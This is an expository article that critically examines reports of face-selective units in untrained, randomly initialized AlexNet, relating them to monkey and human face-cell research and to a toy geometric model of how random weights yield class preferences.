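# Face-selective units in randomly initialized, untrained deep networks

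## Face-selective units and why an untrained network is a test

A face-selective unit is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds more strongly to pictures of faces than to pictures of other things. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long known of nerve cells in the monkey brain that respond in the same way. Such units are not very surprising in networks trained to recognize objects, since training could have produced them. But Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that face-selective units also appear in an untrained network with random weights.

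The strong reading of the finding is that a network's wiring is enough to produce a detector for a concept, which training then refines. A more modest reading is that some of the network's tens of thousands of random units happen to respond more to faces than to other images, and are counted as detectors under a lenient test. Choosing between these readings requires some idea of what a unit is, where the random numbers enter the network, and what a detector would have to do.

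### AlexNet, from filters to units

The network is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet is small and old by current standards, but researchers have studied its single units more closely than those of most other networks.

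AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that it applies small filters across an image. A filter is a grid of numbers, the weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is large where the image is bright under the positive weights and dark under the negative ones. A rectifier then replaces any negative sum with zero. For a filter with weights w₁ to wₙ, inputs x₁ to xₙ and bias b:

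response = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Sliding one filter over the whole image gives a grid of responses called a channel. A unit is one position in a channel. The units in a channel therefore share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they cover.

Later layers apply the same operation to the channels of the previous layer, so their filters combine patterns of responses instead of pixels. Max-pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers and keeps only the largest response in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a channel. Pooling shrinks the grid and makes the result less sensitive to a pattern's exact position.

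| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Inputs per unit | Width of image patch covered (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 363 | 11 |
| Conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 1,200 | 51 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 2,304 | 99 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 1,728 | 131 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 1,728 | 163 |

The last column follows from the filter sizes and the spacing between positions. The search for face-selective units concentrates on Conv5 because, in an image 227 pixels wide, a Conv5 unit covers a patch big enough to hold a whole face, while a Conv1 unit covers perhaps the corner of an eye. Conv5 has 256 channels of 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 units.

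Three fully connected layers then do the classifying. Each of their units takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each class, and the network converts their responses into probabilities. Baek and colleagues discarded these three layers and studied only the convolutional part.

### Random initialization

Every weight in AlexNet starts as a random number. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, which took five to six days. By the end, many Conv1 filters responded to edges of a particular orientation, and others to blobs of colour. An untrained network is the same network before the first adjustment, when its filters look like random noise.

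The random weights usually come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero, so they are equally likely to be positive or negative. For any given image, a random filter's sum is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, and the rectifier sets the output of about half the units to zero.

The spread of the distribution must be chosen more carefully. When a unit adds up n inputs from the previous layer, using independent random weights of standard deviation σ, the typical size of the sum is σ√n times the typical size of an input. Krizhevsky and colleagues used σ = 0.01 in every layer. With 1,728 inputs, that makes the sum about 0.4 times the size of the inputs, and the signal fades over many layers. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that networks with more than eight convolutional layers have trouble learning with a fixed spread like this, but that networks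 of 30 layers can learn when the spread is scaled properly. Baek and colleagues followed this line of work and set σ to √(1/n), so σ√n is 1 and the signal keeps roughly the same strength from layer to layer. This scaling depends only on the number of inputs, so it contains no information about faces or other images.

### Face cells and localizers

The search for face-selective units in networks is modelled on findings in the primate brain. As Tsao recounts in the review *The Macaque Face Patch System*, Charles Gross and coworkers found cells in the temporal lobe of monkeys that responded selectively to complex forms such as hands and faces, though such cells were hard to find. In humans, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. In 12 of 15 people, they found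 an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active when the person viewed faces than when they viewed common objects. Monkeys have comparable regions, called face patches. For *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006), researchers used fMRI to locate the largest face patch in two macaques, then recorded from single neurons inside it. Of the neurons that responded to images, 97% were strongly selective for faces.

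Experimenters find these regions with a localizer, a standard set of images from several categories. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* describes a typical one for monkeys, with 80 images, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, manufactured objects and hands. The experimenter shows them in blocks and marks the places that respond more to faces than to the other four categories. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributes the impact of the 1997 paper more to this method than to its particular findings. The method defines a candidate region separately in each person.

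Studies use different tests to decide whether a cell is "face-selective", so the term means little unless the test is known. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* requires a response to faces at least twice as strong as the response to bodies and fruits. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* instead reports an index, the difference between the responses to two categories divided by their sum. A twofold preference scores 0.33 on that index. Recording sites in the face patches of two monkeys averaged 0.63 and 0.64 for faces against other images, which corresponds to a face response more than four times as large. Baek and colleagues call a unit face-selective if it passes a significance test, which even a small difference can pass if it is reliable.

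### Three claims in the word "detector"

To call something a face detector can be to make any of three claims:

- (a) The unit responds more, on average, to the faces in a set of images than to the other images in that set.
- (b) An experimenter can train a classifier to tell faces from other things using only the units' responses.
- (c) The unit's response tracks faces across new images, and the network uses that response in what it does with faces.

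A hypothetical unit shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a Conv5 unit responds, always with the same strength, to a bright oval above a dark patch. In a localizer made up of portraits, hands, flowers and chairs, many of the portraits fit this pattern because they show a well-lit face above a shaded neck or a dark collar. Say the unit responds to 120 of 200 faces and to 40 of the 200 images in each other class. Its average response to faces is then three times its average response to any other class, so it satisfies claim (a) by the twofold rule and would easily pass a significance test.

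Claim (c) fails because the unit detects faces poorly outside the localizer. It responds to a lit lampshade on a dark stand and to a full moon over a hill, but not to a dark-skinned face above a white shirt. Even if its response rates stayed the same as in the localizer, it would be a poor detector. In a thousand images, 20 of which contain a face, it would respond to 12 of the faces and 196 of the other images, so only about one response in seventeen would be to a face.

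A classifier can still use the unit. On an even mix of faces and other images, the rule "call it a face whenever the unit responds" is right 70% of the time, and a classifier that combines many units with different accidental preferences can do better. It may not even need face-selective units. If one unit responds equally to faces and flowers and another responds only to flowers, subtracting the second response from the first leaves a response only to faces. Success at claim (b) therefore shows that the responses contain enough information to separate the images, but the concept "face" comes from the labels the experimenter used to train the classifier.

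Claim (c) is hard to meet even for fully trained networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on trained AlexNet. One of these, precision, is based on the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, and is the share of them that belongs to a single class. Earlier researchers had counted a unit as an object detector if that share exceeded 75%. A unit with 50 lamps in its top 60 would qualify, at 83%, even if it responded to almost none of the other lamps in ImageNet, which has roughly a thousand images per class. When Gale and colleagues counted hits and false alarms over some 720,000 correctly classified images, the most selective units missed most members of their class, responded to many images outside it, or both. They concluded that such networks learn no object detectors in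 their hidden layers. Their standard fits the word "detector", but it is severe, since a network can also represent an object by a pattern across many units, none of which would pass alone.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with face cells. Tsao asks how anyone can know that a cell codes faces and not some other object that nobody has shown it. Part of the answer came from an artificial face with 11 regions of varying brightness, which allowed a comparison of all 55 pairs of regions. Almost 100 cells responded more when the left eye was darker than the nose, and none had the opposite preference. The preferred contrasts were also the ones that hold for real faces under changing light. A dark eye beside a brighter nose is hardly a more sophisticated pattern than a bright oval above a dark patch, but the monkey cells are convincing because their preferences agree with one another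 and with what stays constant in real faces. We would not expect accidental preferences to agree in this way.

Evidence that face-selective units are used to detect faces requires intervening on them. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) used a drug to inactivate one face patch in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not bodies or objects, and inactivating areas outside the patch did not affect face detection.

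No such experiment is possible on an untrained network, because it performs no face task that it could get worse at. Its classification layers, if kept, are as random as the rest, and their 1,000 outputs correspond to no classes. The "uses" half of claim (c) therefore cannot be tested until someone adds a trained part. Claims (a) and (b) can still be tested, and so can whether a unit tracks faces across new images.

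### Where a detector in an untrained network could come from

If a unit in trained AlexNet passes a strict test for face selectivity, its preference has several possible origins. People appear in many of the training photographs, even though, as Baek and colleagues point out, ImageNet has no class labelled "face". Human workers supplied the labels, so human concepts also shaped the weights. Results from animals are no easier to interpret, because nobody can fully control how much a young animal sees of one category, and evolution has already shaped its brain before birth. In an untrained network, neither images nor labels have influenced the weights, so a face-selective unit can only come from the architecture, from chance, or from the way the experimenter looked for it.

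Even an untrained convolutional network reflects its designers' knowledge of photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose convolutional networks because these make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", namely that nearby pixels depend on one another and that the same kinds of pattern occur all over a picture. Small filters build in the first assumption, and shared weights build in the second. If the architecture is responsible for a preference, units with that preference should appear with every new set of random weights, and changing the depth or the pooling should change how many there are.

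An untrained unit can appear face-selective by chance in two ways. First, among 43,264 units, some will have weights that happen to make them respond more strongly to faces than to chairs, and others the reverse. This preference is accidental but real. Because the weights are fixed once drawn, the unit may well keep responding more strongly to faces in photographs that weren't used to select it. Second, the particular faces in a localizer may share a tilt or a patch of shadow that faces in general do not. A unit that responds to that feature will lose its preference when tested on new images.

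Finding face-selective units also depends on the experimenter, who decides which categories to compare, how large or how reliable a difference must be, and which units to keep. A unit that responds to a bright oval would count as face-selective if faces were compared with hands, flowers and chairs, but not if they were compared with lampshades. If experimenters select the units that respond most strongly to a set of faces and then measure them on the same faces, they will find a preference even if the responses are pure noise. Kanwisher and colleagues avoided this in 1997 by using one comparison to define each person's face area and then running new tests inside it. This precaution matters much more when there are tens of thousands of random units to choose from.

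## The 2021 experiment on a random AlexNet

The experiment grew out of a dispute over whether face-selective cells need visual experience to develop. Monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop normal face regions, but adults blind since birth still have regions that respond selectively to faces. Baek and colleagues tested an untrained network because it has had no visual experience.

### Two earlier versions

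Baek, Song and colleagues first reported the finding in November 2019 in the preprint *Spontaneous Generation of Face Recognition in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*. A 2020 conference abstract by Song, Baek and colleagues, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, described how AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to faces and to 15 classes of other images.

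Their network was untrained only in a loose sense. They had randomly permuted its weights, and according to a companion abstract by the same group, on units that respond to particular numbers of dots, the weights in that study came from a trained AlexNet. Permuting the weights destroys their arrangement, so a filter for vertical edges turns into noise. But it keeps their values, and training had determined how many of those were large or small, positive or negative. A preference for faces in the permuted network could be partly due to this distribution of values.

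For the 2021 article, Baek and colleagues set every weight and bias to new random values, so nothing from training remained. They also cut the comparison classes from 15 to five. If a unit has to prefer faces to every other class, the test is easier to pass with fewer classes. It is hard to tell how much easier, because Song and colleagues gave no count of face-selective units in the abstract.

### The images and the selection rule

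Baek and colleagues took their images from a localizer that other researchers had built for fMRI experiments on people. They selected and modified six classes of grayscale pictures: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, which are made by cutting faces into small patches and shuffling them. Each class had 260 images. They used 200 randomly chosen images from each class to screen the units and kept the remaining 60 for other tests.

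Baek and colleagues matched the classes in luminance, contrast, size and position. If the faces had been brighter than the chairs, for example, any unit that responds to brightness would have looked face-selective. They put every item on a phase-scrambled background, a cloudy texture with the coarse and fine variation of a photograph but no recognizable object. They also checked that images within a class were about as similar, pixel by pixel, as images from different classes.

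They then showed the 1,200 screening images to the network, recorded every unit's responses, and applied a rank-sum test. To compare one unit's responses to two classes, such as faces and hands, the test ranks all 400 responses from weakest to strongest and adds up the ranks of the responses to faces. If the unit responds similarly to both classes, this sum should be about half the total of all the ranks. The P value is the probability of getting a sum at least as far from half, in either direction, when there is no real difference between the classes.

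This section follows Baek and colleagues in calling a unit face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the five other classes, with P < 0.001 for each comparison. Testing all 43,264 Conv5 units in one network requires over 200,000 comparisons. Baek and colleagues reported uncorrected P values and did not tighten the threshold to account for that number.

The article's definition refers to "any non-face class", but does not make clear whether scrambled faces count as one. The group's follow-up, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022), suggests that they might. In it, Cheon, Baek and Paik looked for units that prefer one kind of furniture or household object, and compared each target class with eight other classes and with scrambled images of the target. If the 2021 rule worked the same way, units counted as face-selective only if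 they preferred whole faces to scrambled ones.

### How many units, and in which layers

Baek and colleagues found an average of 250 face-selective units in Conv5 across 100 random networks, with a standard deviation of 63. The average is 0.579% of the layer's units. The last column of the table shows the shares they reported multiplied by the standard sizes of AlexNet's layers.

| Layer | Units in the layer | Share face-selective | Approximate number |
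|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 290,400 | 0.008% | 23 |
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.047% | 88 |
| Conv3 | 64,896 | 0.491% | 319 |
| Conv4 | 64,896 | 0.534% | 347 |
| Conv5 | 43,264 | 0.579% | 250 |

Baek and colleagues describe this as an increase through the hierarchy and compare it with the monkey brain, where face cells are most common in the middle and higher areas. They take it as a sign that face selectivity needs several stages of filtering and rectifying. But most of the increase happens between Conv2 and Conv3, where the share of face-selective units grows tenfold. The differences among the last three layers are smaller than the variation between random networks, and Conv4 has a larger number of face-selective units than Conv5.

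The patch of the image that a unit covers also grows with depth, nearly doubling in width between Conv2 and Conv3. A unit may need several stages of processing to prefer faces, or it may only need to cover enough of the face at once. The layer profile fits both explanations equally well. Testing a shallow random network with very large filters could distinguish between them.

All 169 units of a Conv5 channel share one filter, and neighbouring units cover patches only 16 pixels apart. Baek and colleagues found that units with the same filter differ in their selectivity from place to place, and that no particular filter produces most of the face-selective units. There is about one such unit per channel on average, whereas one might expect many in a channel whose random filter happened to be a good template for faces. Whether a unit is face-selective therefore depends on both its filter and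 the part of the picture it covers. Because the localizer's faces all sit in much the same position, a given unit always covers much the same part of them.

The experiment's most robust result is that these units appeared in network after network, so they were not produced by one lucky set of random numbers. This does not yet show that the architecture favours faces. Determining whether it does requires counting the units that prefer other things.

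### Scores beside those of monkey neurons

A significance test tells us that a preference is reliable, and a separate measure is needed for its strength. Baek and colleagues used a face-selectivity index (FSI) in the form of a d-prime:

FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_non-face) / 2)

The numerator is the difference between the two average responses. The denominator is the typical spread of responses within a class, where σ² is the variance. An index of 0 means no preference, and an index of 1 means the averages differ by one typical spread. The index pools all the non-face images, whereas the selection rule treats each non-face class separately.

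The imaginary unit described earlier responds to a bright oval above a dark patch. If each response has a strength of 1, the unit's average response is 0.6 for faces and 0.2 for other images, with variances of 0.24 and 0.16. Its index is therefore 0.4 divided by √0.2, or about 0.89. The same unit scores 0.5 on the difference-over-sum index, so scores from the two formulas cannot be compared directly.

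Baek and colleagues calculated the FSI for 465 face-selective units and for 158 neurons that other researchers had recorded in monkeys. A rank-sum test found no significant difference between the two groups (P = 0.077), so they called the groups' average indices comparable. The effect size they report is also small. For a unit and a neuron picked at random, the odds on which has the higher index are roughly 55 to 45.

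A second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, did find a difference (P = 0.00025). It compares whole distributions, so it can detect a difference in spread or shape between groups whose typical values agree. With samples of 465 and 158, a P value that low requires some score for which the percentage of members below it is about 19 points higher in one group than in the other. Together, the tests suggest that the units and the neurons have similar typical scores but different distributions. The evidence for similar typical scores is limited, because a P value of 0.077 means only that the test failed to find a difference, which doesn't prove that the groups are equal.

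Baek and colleagues use the 465 units to test a classifier and to generate preferred images, but they do not explain why there are so many when the average is 250. The number is more than three standard deviations above the average, which would be very unusual among a hundred networks. Chance probably does not explain it, because another analysis, on the effects of training, includes 4,267 face-selective units from untrained networks. If these came from the ten networks that Baek and colleagues counted for that analysis, the average there was about 427. The average for ten networks drawn in the same way as the original hundred should be within about 40 of 250. Some detail of the set-up, such as the screening images or the way the weights were drawn, presumably differed between the analyses.

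The main finding holds with either count, because 250 and 465 units are both small fractions of the layer. But the share of face-selective units in a random AlexNet could be 0.6% or 1.1%, depending on something that readers of the article cannot identify, and the comparison with monkeys uses units from the set-up that gave the higher count. Baek and colleagues also compared the 465 units with a control in which they shuffled the units' responses among the images. The real scores were clearly higher under several definitions of the index.

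### Scrambled faces, textures and new faces

A unit could pass the selection rule by responding to a part of the face, such as an eye, regardless of how the parts are arranged. Baek and colleagues tested this with two kinds of altered face. Scrambled faces keep the parts but lose the arrangement. Texforms keep an image's texture statistics, so a face becomes a blurry image with skin-like shading and no recognizable features.

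The face-selective units responded significantly more to the 200 intact faces than to the 200 scrambled ones or to 100 texforms. The difference between intact and scrambled faces is weak evidence if the selection rule already required it. It is more useful to compare scrambled faces with other objects. The units responded no more to scrambled faces than to hands or chairs, and if anything responded less, whereas units that detected eyes and mouths wherever they occur should have responded more. Texforms also produced no stronger response than the other objects. Baek and colleagues concluded that the units respond to "the global context of faces instead of the local components".

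The results support one half of that conclusion better than the other. They count against a simple preference for a single facial feature, but an intact face differs from a shuffled one in many ways besides being a face. For example, it has one smooth outline and a large bright area in the middle. A unit that prefers a bright oval above a dark patch would also respond less to the shuffled version. The sample sizes are numbers of images, so these tests show how the units respond as a group, but not how many would pass individually.

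The units also responded more strongly to faces that had not been used to select them than to non-face images. This held for all four sets of new faces: 50 held-out faces from the localizer, 16 images from Tsao's monkey experiments, 50 photographs from VGGFace2 (a public collection of faces that vary in pose and age), and 50 artificial faces from a program called FaceGen. It held for the last two sets in both colour and grayscale. All P values were about 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

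This is evidence against one of the chance explanations, that the units were responding to a quirk of the 200 screening faces. But the new sets contain only faces, so they don't test whether the units also respond to new kinds of object. The imaginary unit would respond to the new faces, but it would also respond to lampshades.

Baek and colleagues also moved, resized and rotated the images. Single units kept their preference for faces over a fairly wide range of these changes, comparable to the range in monkey neurons, and responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, as monkey neurons do. To test changes of viewpoint, the team used ten people's faces at five angles, from one profile to the other. Some units responded about equally at all five angles, and these viewpoint-invariant units were more common in higher layers, again as in monkeys.

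The criterion for viewpoint invariance is weak. A unit counted as invariant if a statistical test found no significant difference in its responses across angles. With ten faces per angle, a unit whose responses vary widely from face to face can pass because there is too little data to detect a difference. Cheon and colleagues tested viewpoint with more images, rendered from three-dimensional models. In their example, a toilet-selective unit still preferred toilets when they were turned 45 degrees, but not 90 degrees.

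### Stronger and weaker weights

To test whether the result depended on how the weights were drawn, Baek and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the weights from 5% to 200% of its original value, using both a Gaussian distribution and a uniform one, in which all values within a range are equally likely. Across 30 networks, neither the number of face-selective units nor their FSI changed much, and the researchers called the emergence of these units highly robust to connection strength.

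Much of this robustness follows from arithmetic. In a network with only filters, rectifiers and max-pooling, and no biases, halving every weight in one layer halves every response in the layers above. This doesn't change the result of the rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the responses. The FSI also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Biases disturb this scaling, as would any normalizing step between layers, so the experiment could have come out differently, but we would still expect large changes in the spread of the weights to have modest effects. Switching from a Gaussian to a uniform distribution is also a mild change, because each Conv5 unit adds up 1,728 randomly weighted inputs, and sums of that many terms are nearly Gaussian whichever distribution the individual weights follow.

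In the 2021 experiment, 5% of the standard variation in the weights was enough for face-selective units to appear, which makes an earlier result by the same group surprising. In a 2020 abstract, Song and colleagues drew random weights from the distribution of a trained AlexNet's weights and then reduced their variation. The number of face-selective units fell abruptly when the variation reached 52% of the trained value. They concluded that variation in the random connections drove the selectivity.

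The group did not discuss the discrepancy in the 2021 article. The biases may explain it. If they kept their trained values while the weights shrank, the negative biases would eventually outweigh the signal, and the rectifier would set the output of many units to zero. The abstract contains too little detail to check this. Whatever the reason, the finding holds for standard initialization and a wide range around it, but not for every network with random weights.

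### Units for horns, flowers and toilets

The counts for the other classes are the most relevant to what architecture contributes. In the analysis with 465 face-selective units, Baek and colleagues also report 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Over half of the selective units were selective for horns and about a third for faces.

These numbers show that the random network has no special preference for faces. They also show that its selective units are not spread evenly over the classes, as they would be if a random unit were equally likely to prefer any class. Something about the horn and face images in this set makes units more likely to prefer them over the hand images. The architecture may well contribute, since it determines which differences between images survive five layers of random filtering. If so, its effect depends on properties of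 the pictures, not on the concept a person would use to label them.

The same analysis includes 7,776 units with no selective response to any class. Together with the 1,414 selective units, they make up only about a fifth of Conv5. The remaining 34,000 or so presumably respond differently to some classes without preferring any one of them to all the others. If so, random units normally respond unevenly to the classes, and the face-selective units are those that happen to respond most strongly to faces by a clear enough margin.

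Baek and colleagues also showed 50 random networks the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They found selective units for 39 classes and none for the other 961. One of the 39 was the gazania, a flower like a large daisy. Like the face-selective units, the gazania-selective units responded less to scrambled images and texforms of their class than to the original images. The contrast with the six-class experiment is smaller than it appears, because a unit selective for one class among a thousand has to respond more to that class than to many more alternatives, some of them very similar. For example, a unit that responds to daisy-shaped things counts as gazania-selective only if it responds more to gazanias than to daisies.

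The classes with many selective units tended to have simple shapes. Baek and colleagues suggest that images of such a class produce similar responses in the network and so form a tighter cluster, which makes units more likely to prefer the whole class. They offer this as a reason why neuroscientists find face cells much more readily than cells for other objects, since faces may simply be objects with a plain and distinctive layout.

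In a 2022 follow-up, Cheon and colleagues applied the same threshold of P below 0.001 to nine classes of furniture and household objects, with 200 images per class. Across 20 random networks, they found an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six classes, which included chairs, beds and tables, averaged 32 each. The toilet-selective units were more than twice as numerous as the 250 face-selective units in the main count, even though they had to respond more strongly to toilets than to nine sets of comparison images. The two image sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but no one would take these counts as evidence that toilet detection is innate.

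### What Baek and colleagues concluded

Their main conclusion is that random feedforward connections "may be sufficient for initializing primitive face-selectivity", and likewise selectivity for other objects. Their stronger claim, that this selectivity enables the network to detect faces, rests on a classifier they trained on the units' responses. They also point to the synthetic images that drive the units most strongly, in which they see a face-like configuration.

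Baek and colleagues describe the untrained preference as "primitive". They state that it need not match the tuning of an adult animal, and they expect experience to refine it. When they trained their networks, the preference for faces became stronger or weaker depending on the images. They cite a biological parallel in infant monkeys, which at about a month old already have neurons broadly tuned to faces in the areas where adults have face cells. A month-old monkey has usually seen plenty of faces, so this finding is consistent with their account, but the tuning could also have come from experience. They also acknowledge that brains do not work by convolution.

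Another limit is that the selectivity may be innate without being spontaneous. The 2019 and 2020 titles described it as spontaneous, a word that is missing from the 2021 title but still appears in the text. In the discussion, Baek and colleagues distinguish the two terms. A preference is innate if it does not depend on experience, so one that comes from random weights is innate. Calling it spontaneous also requires assuming that random wiring can arise in a brain without a complicated process. If genes have to direct the growth of that wiring, the preference is innate but not spontaneous.

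Baek and colleagues add that random wiring cannot easily explain why face cells sit in the same regions in different individuals, because each new draw of random weights in their networks produces a different set of face-selective units. Genes might therefore determine where in the brain a randomly formed preference for faces survives and gets refined, even if they do not specify the preference itself. The researchers say that deciding between these possibilities will require evidence on how random wiring develops.

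## How random weights produce a preference for one image class

Baek and colleagues found far more units selective for horns and faces than for hands, so an explanation of how random weights produce a preference for faces should also account for this imbalance. A toy model with a single unit and no rectifier is enough to show the main idea. The parts of AlexNet it leaves out are discussed afterwards.

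### A linear unit

Without a rectifier, a unit's response is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, written w·x, where w is the list of random weights and x is the list of inputs from an image. A bias would shift the response to every image by the same amount, so it can be ignored. Because the unit only multiplies and adds, its average response to a class equals its response to the average image of that class. If μ_k is the average image of class k:

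mean response to class k = w·μ_k

The difference between the unit's average response to faces and to some other class c is then:

gap = w·(μ_face − μ_c)

The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The gap between a unit's average responses to faces and to class c is a sum of these weights, each multiplied by a constant, so it is also Gaussian. Across many random units, the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ‖μ_face − μ_c‖, where ‖μ_face − μ_c‖ is the distance between the two average images. Half of all units therefore prefer faces to class c, and the rest prefer class c. The typical size of the preference is proportional to the distance between the average images. If the average face is twice as far from the average chair as from the average flower, the typical face–chair gap is twice the typical face–flower gap.

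A random unit will have some preference between any two classes whose average images differ. Preferring faces to every other class at once is harder, and how likely it is depends on how the average images relate to one another. Suppose the average hand image is a blend of 20% average horn, 40% average face and 40% average flower. A linear unit's average response to hands is then the same blend of its average responses to horns, faces and flowers. This blend can't exceed the largest of those three responses, so no linear unit can respond most strongly to hands.

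The set of all such blends is the convex hull of the points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the equivalent result for language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers and predict the next word with the same kind of weighted sum. If a word lies inside the hull of the other words, at least one word on the hull always gets a higher probability.

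### An example with two pixels

The table shows five classes of imaginary images that have only two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey. The positions are invented.

| Class | Average image (top pixel, bottom pixel) | Units that respond most to it | Units that do so with a lead of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | (20, 0) | 38% | 32% |
| Faces | (−5, 10) | 29% | 18% |
| Flowers | (−5, −10) | 29% | 18% |
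| Chairs | (−6, 0) | 3% | 0% |
| Hands | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |

A unit with weights of −0.5 and 1 has an average response to faces of (−0.5 × −5) + (1 × 10) = 12.5. Its average response is 3 for chairs, 0 for hands, −7.5 for flowers and −10 for horns, so it prefers faces.

Doubling both weights doubles all five responses and leaves their order unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters. Two independent Gaussian weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of units that prefer a class is therefore the share of directions in which that class gets the strongest response. Damle and Sun (2014), in *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization*, use this rule in any number of dimensions and prove that a corner of the hull with a small share sticks out only slightly from the hull of the other corners. The average chair is such a corner,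 lying just 1 unit beyond the line between the average face and the average flower.

To pass a significance test, a unit's lead must also be large relative to the variation within each class. To approximate this, the last column counts only units that lead by at least 5 when their weights are scaled to a length of 1. The best possible weights for chairs are −1 and 0, which give a response of 6 to chairs and 5 to both faces and flowers. Chairs therefore never lead by more than 1, so no unit counts as preferring them. About a third of the units no longer count as preferring any class.

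### From two pixels to Conv5

A Conv5 unit adds up 1,728 inputs from Conv4. This sum is linear before the rectifier, so the toy model describes it exactly if μ_k is the average pattern of Conv4 responses within the unit's window rather than the average image. Units that share a filter but cover different parts of the image have different μ_k, so their preferences can differ.

In a space with so many dimensions, one of six averages would rarely lie inside the hull of the other five. Few classes are therefore completely prevented from coming first, but a class whose average lies only slightly outside the hull has a small share of the units. Demeter and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their language models. Among the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities, the average peak probability rose from 0.4% to 40% as the lists of numbers grew from 50 entries to 200.

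The model also predicts that a unit's preference for one class will be weaker when there are more classes. If a unit's average responses to the classes were independent Gaussian numbers, the highest of six would exceed the second highest by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and the highest of a thousand by only about 0.3. If Conv5's units were split evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 43 would have their strongest average response to each class, but many of their leads would be too small to pass the test. This is consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding that 961 of those classes had no selective units.

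### Rectifiers, pooling and depth

In the linear model, a unit's preference depends only on the average of each class, but a rectifier makes the variation within a class matter too. Suppose a unit's sum is 10 for half the images in one class, −10 for the other half, and 0 for every image in a second class. Both averages are 0, so a linear unit has no preference. The rectifier turns −10 into 0, which raises the first average to 5 and leaves the second at 0. A class with varied images can therefore get the strongest response from a rectified unit even if its average lies inside the hull of the others, so the hull argument does not strictly hold for rectified units.

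Stacking random layers with rectifiers also makes all images more alike. As *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) explains, a wide random layer without rectifiers roughly preserves the similarity between two inputs, while one with rectifiers increases it. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs of equal strength, the cosine after a wide, fully connected layer with rectifiers is:

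ρ_out = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

Two unrelated inputs start at an angle of 90 degrees. Over the first five layers, the formula gives angles of 71, 60, 53, 47 and 43 degrees. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the angle between any two inputs keeps shrinking towards zero as the network gets deeper.

Preferences can survive this shrinkage because the variation within each class shrinks along with the gaps between classes. But under the formula, more similar inputs always give more similar outputs, so stacking wide, fully connected random layers can't gather scattered images of faces into a cluster. Yet Cheon and colleagues found that their object images clustered by class in the responses of Conv5, but not when compared pixel by pixel.

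The clustering probably comes from convolution and pooling, which make responses less sensitive to a pattern's exact position. Two faces whose outlines lie a few pixels apart may have poorly correlated pixel values but still produce similar pooled responses. If this is right, the architecture contributes to face selectivity by tolerating small shifts, and this tolerance works just as well for other image classes, such as toilets.

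Rectifiers and max-pooling can also bias the output units of an untrained classifier toward one label. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed photographs of dogs and cats through a random two-layer convolutional network. With average pooling and an activation function that gives both negative and positive values, the network usually assigned about half the images to each label. With rectifiers and max-pooling, it usually assigned nearly all of them to the same label.

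Rectified responses are never negative, so their average is above zero. The random weights of the next layer multiply that average and give each unit its own general level of response, high or low, whatever the image shows. Francazi and colleagues proved that greater depth amplifies this effect but can't start it. A high general level is not a preference for a class, and it can't by itself get a unit selected under Baek and colleagues' rule, which compares a unit's responses only with one another. The level does affect how well the linear model fits. A unit with a high level rarely has a negative sum for the rectifier to set to zero, so it behaves much like a linear unit. A unit with a low level responds only to the few images that match its weights best.

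### Clusters and the number of selective units

To test their idea that tightly clustered classes produce more selective units, Baek and colleagues used the silhouette index, a standard measure of clustering:

silhouette index = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from the images of a class to their centroid (the average response pattern for the class), and b is the average distance between the centroids of different classes. The index approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and it is 0 when a equals b.

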